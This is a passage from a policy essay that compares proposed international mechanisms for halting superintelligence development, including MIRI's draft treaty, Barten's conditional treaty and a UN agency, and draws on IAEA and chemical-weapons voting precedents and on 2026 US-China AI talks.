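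Article VIII is meant to slow this progress by restricting research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or make cheating harder to detect, including work on more efficient training methods and better AI chips. A division with a representative from each member state would sort this work into controlled research, which it would monitor, and banned research. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance general cognitive abilities.

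Suppose a team building a model for drug discovery finds a way to train it with a tenth of the usual computation. The purpose is allowed, but the method might work just as well for a general-purpose model. The division would have to forecast how much the method would help someone build superintelligence, which is nearly as hard as judging a finished system. It would also have to act before publication, because nobody can recall an idea once others have read it. In the United States, an order blocking publication might violate the constitutional protection of free speech. The government tried to stop a magazine from printing an account of the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

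The technical body could also allow runs above the cap for purposes such as self-driving vehicles and medicine, and could pause a permitted run that showed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". Both powers require a judgement about a particular system.

Ending the halt would require the largest judgement. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions: a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. The articles include none of these conditions and name no one to certify that they have been met. Presumably the Council would have to amend the agreement, so either government could keep the halt in place indefinitely. That is a sensible default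 if superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI believes, but a government falling behind economically might use its veto for reasons other than safety.

The voting rules fail in the most serious disputes. Since the Council acts by consensus, it could never find the United States or China in breach without that government's vote. Article XII lets a state act on its own if it has credible evidence that another is trying to build superintelligence. The state would begin with measures such as sanctions and could attack data centres as a last resort. The Council would review the action afterwards. In such a crisis, each government would decide for itself whether another was trying to build superintelligence, probably from secret intelligence.

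Scher and colleagues argue that states would defend themselves in any case, and that an explicit rule would deter cheating and limit abuse. The argument is fairly persuasive when applied to a small country with one secret data centre. But a mistaken attack by the United States or China on the other could start a war between nuclear powers, and a threat to take that risk may not be credible.

### Safety institutes or a UN agency

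Otto Barten, founder of the Dutch non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in *Time* in November 2024. Countries including at least the United States and China would promise to halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. Public AI safety institutes, such as those in Britain and the United States, would decide when AI had come that close.

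This would be much less restrictive than MIRI's cap, because nobody would have to stop yet. But it needs the judgement that the cap avoids, and leaves it to institutes that work for rival governments. Barten's article did not settle what should happen if the institutes disagreed. Suppose the American and Chinese institutes would each recognise 80% of dangerous systems and wrongly flag 10% of the others, independently of each other. If either could trigger a halt, they would catch 96% of the dangerous systems and wrongly stop 19% of the rest. If both had to agree, they would catch 64% and wrongly stop 1%.

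The institutes would probably not be independent of their governments either. The Commerce Secretary has already changed the American institute's mission. A government that was ahead in AI would want its institute to report no danger, while one that was behind would benefit from an alarm.

The Millennium Project, a network of futurists, favours a UN agency. In late 2023 it surveyed more than 200 people about controlling AGI, which it defined as general-purpose AI that can edit its own code and solve novel problems about as well as people or better. Its *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) sets out a scheme in which national governments would license AGI systems and the agency would certify their licensing procedures. Developers would have to prove that a system was safe before it was licensed. The agency would also watch for signs of superintelligence,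 which the report describes as AI that sets its own goals and acts beyond human control and understanding.

If the agency saw such signs, it would warn governments and suggest what to do. It could make a finding, but national governments would decide whether to order a halt. The licensing scheme would also cover only non-military systems, which is a serious gap because armed forces have strong reasons to want superintelligence. Only 47% of participants thought a system led by a UN agency would be highly effective, and no other governance model did much better. The participants were not a representative sample of experts, so the figure mainly shows that even people interested enough to take part were divided.

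### Inspectors report and governments vote

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) assigns fact-finding and judgment to different bodies. Its inspectors check nuclear material against what a country has declared, and the Director General reports the results. The Board of Governors, made up of 35 governments, decides whether the country has broken its obligations and can refer it to the UN Security Council. The Board has found Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria in non-compliance.

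The Board doesn't always draw the conclusion that the inspectors' facts suggest. In November 2003 the Director General reported that Iran had for years failed to declare nuclear material and activities, but the Board did not call this non-compliance until September 2005. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium. The Board expressed concern but did not find South Korea in non-compliance. South Korea's activities were far smaller than Iran's, and it cooperated, but it was also an American ally.

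In June 2025 the IAEA Board again found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, so a consensus rule like MIRI's would have prevented the finding. The next day Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites, an attack it had planned long before. A ruling that a country was secretly building superintelligence could likewise give cover to a government that had already decided to strike.

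Nuclear inspection is a good model for enforcing a compute cap, because inspectors can count chips much as they count fuel rods. It is a poorer model for judging what a system can do, because intelligence has no agreed threshold like the 8 kilograms of plutonium that the IAEA uses as roughly the amount that could make a bomb.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons also has a technical secretariat and a council of governments. In April 2020 its investigators reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons in 2017. Member states suspended Syria's voting rights a year later, by 87 votes to 15. The investigators could identify the attacker only because, in 2018, members had given the secretariat the power to do so, after Russia vetoed the renewal of an earlier joint investigation with the UN. A government that can't refute a finding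 may be able to abolish the body that made it, so an AI treaty should not make its inspectors' existence depend on regular votes.

### Which way a divided council falls

Two weapons treaties set opposite defaults when one state requests an inspection of another. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, an on-site inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 council members vote for it.

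Suppose a council of 51 governments votes on an inspection, with 17 for, 17 against and 17 abstaining. Under the test-ban rule, the request would fail because it needs 30 votes in favour. Under the chemical weapons rule, the inspection would go ahead because stopping it takes 39 votes. A government that abstains to avoid offending anyone therefore helps block the inspection under the first rule and helps it proceed under the second.

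| Procedure | Votes needed | Result of a deadlock | Times used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | 31 of 41 to stop it | Inspection | Never |
| Test-ban on-site inspection | 30 of 51 to approve it | No inspection | Never |
| Iran snapback | 9 of 15, without a veto, to prevent it | Sanctions return | Once, in 2025 |
| Challenge inspection in the MIRI draft | Both governments to approve it | No inspection | – |

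The test-ban rule has never been used because the treaty is not yet in force. The chemical weapons treaty has been in force since 1997, yet no state has ever requested a challenge inspection. A request is a public accusation that may expose the accuser's intelligence sources, and an inspection that finds nothing would be embarrassing. A favourable voting rule therefore does not help if every government is afraid to request an inspection. The MIRI draft partly addresses this by letting the Council take up a case based on the technical body's analysis, but a suspected government that sat on the Council could still veto the inspection.

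Snapback, the mechanism that restored UN sanctions on Iran, shows how a veto can prevent delay. In 2015 the Security Council agreed to lift its sanctions as part of a deal limiting Iran's nuclear programme, and they ended in January 2016. If a party to the deal complained of serious violations, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany complained on 28 August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got only four votes in September, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month.

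An AI treaty could copy this by making permission to train lapse 30 days after a complaint unless the council voted to extend it. Neither the United States nor China could then protect its own project by vetoing a halt, but each could stop the other's work with a groundless complaint. That danger would be smaller if every complaint halted both countries' projects, though a government that was behind might still accept a halt to its own project in order to stop its rival's. Enforcement would also be difficult. Russia and China refused to recognise the restored sanctions on Iran, and a halt to AI training would achieve very little if one of the two leading AI powers refused to recognise it.

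### Washington and Beijing so far

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI, but they have not discussed creating a body that could order either of them to stop. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, they agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, a first session took place during trade talks in September. Later that month, President Trump and President Xi agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

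InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not explain which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to share. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. An international halt would need similar domestic laws with much stronger inspection powers.

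The two governments have not even agreed on what to call the technology. The White House said they had agreed on the term "super intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, and it kept referring to artificial intelligence. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that when the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they discussed superintelligence but not its definition.

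Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Earlier in November, he said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Such an exchange would be useful groundwork for a technical secretariat, because inspectors from rival countries can't agree on a result if they don't accept the same tests.

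Trump has ruled out anything stronger at the global level. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, he told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States would not allow any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI. But China wants the UN to have a central role, and its foreign ministry repeated this position, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

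A UN agency like the Millennium Project's therefore has almost no chance while Trump is in office. An agreement between the United States and China is slightly more plausible, since he has already accepted some bilateral commitments and MIRI's draft would give him a veto. But it would require him to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres, and his administration tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

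MIRI's staff don't expect governments to adopt their draft all at once. Their *Summary* proposes that the two countries begin by making joint promises about the use of AI and tracking their own chips. The countries would then set up secure communication channels and tell each other about major training runs, and only afterwards negotiate limits. The military understanding and the incident channel fit the early part of this plan. Neither government has announced that it will notify the other of training runs.

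Hostile governments can agree to intrusive inspections. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union banned a class of missiles and let each other's inspectors into missile bases. But both sides knew what a missile was, and the negotiations had begun six years earlier. If training became three times as efficient every year over six years of talks, a model that takes about 7 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take only 10²⁴ by the end.
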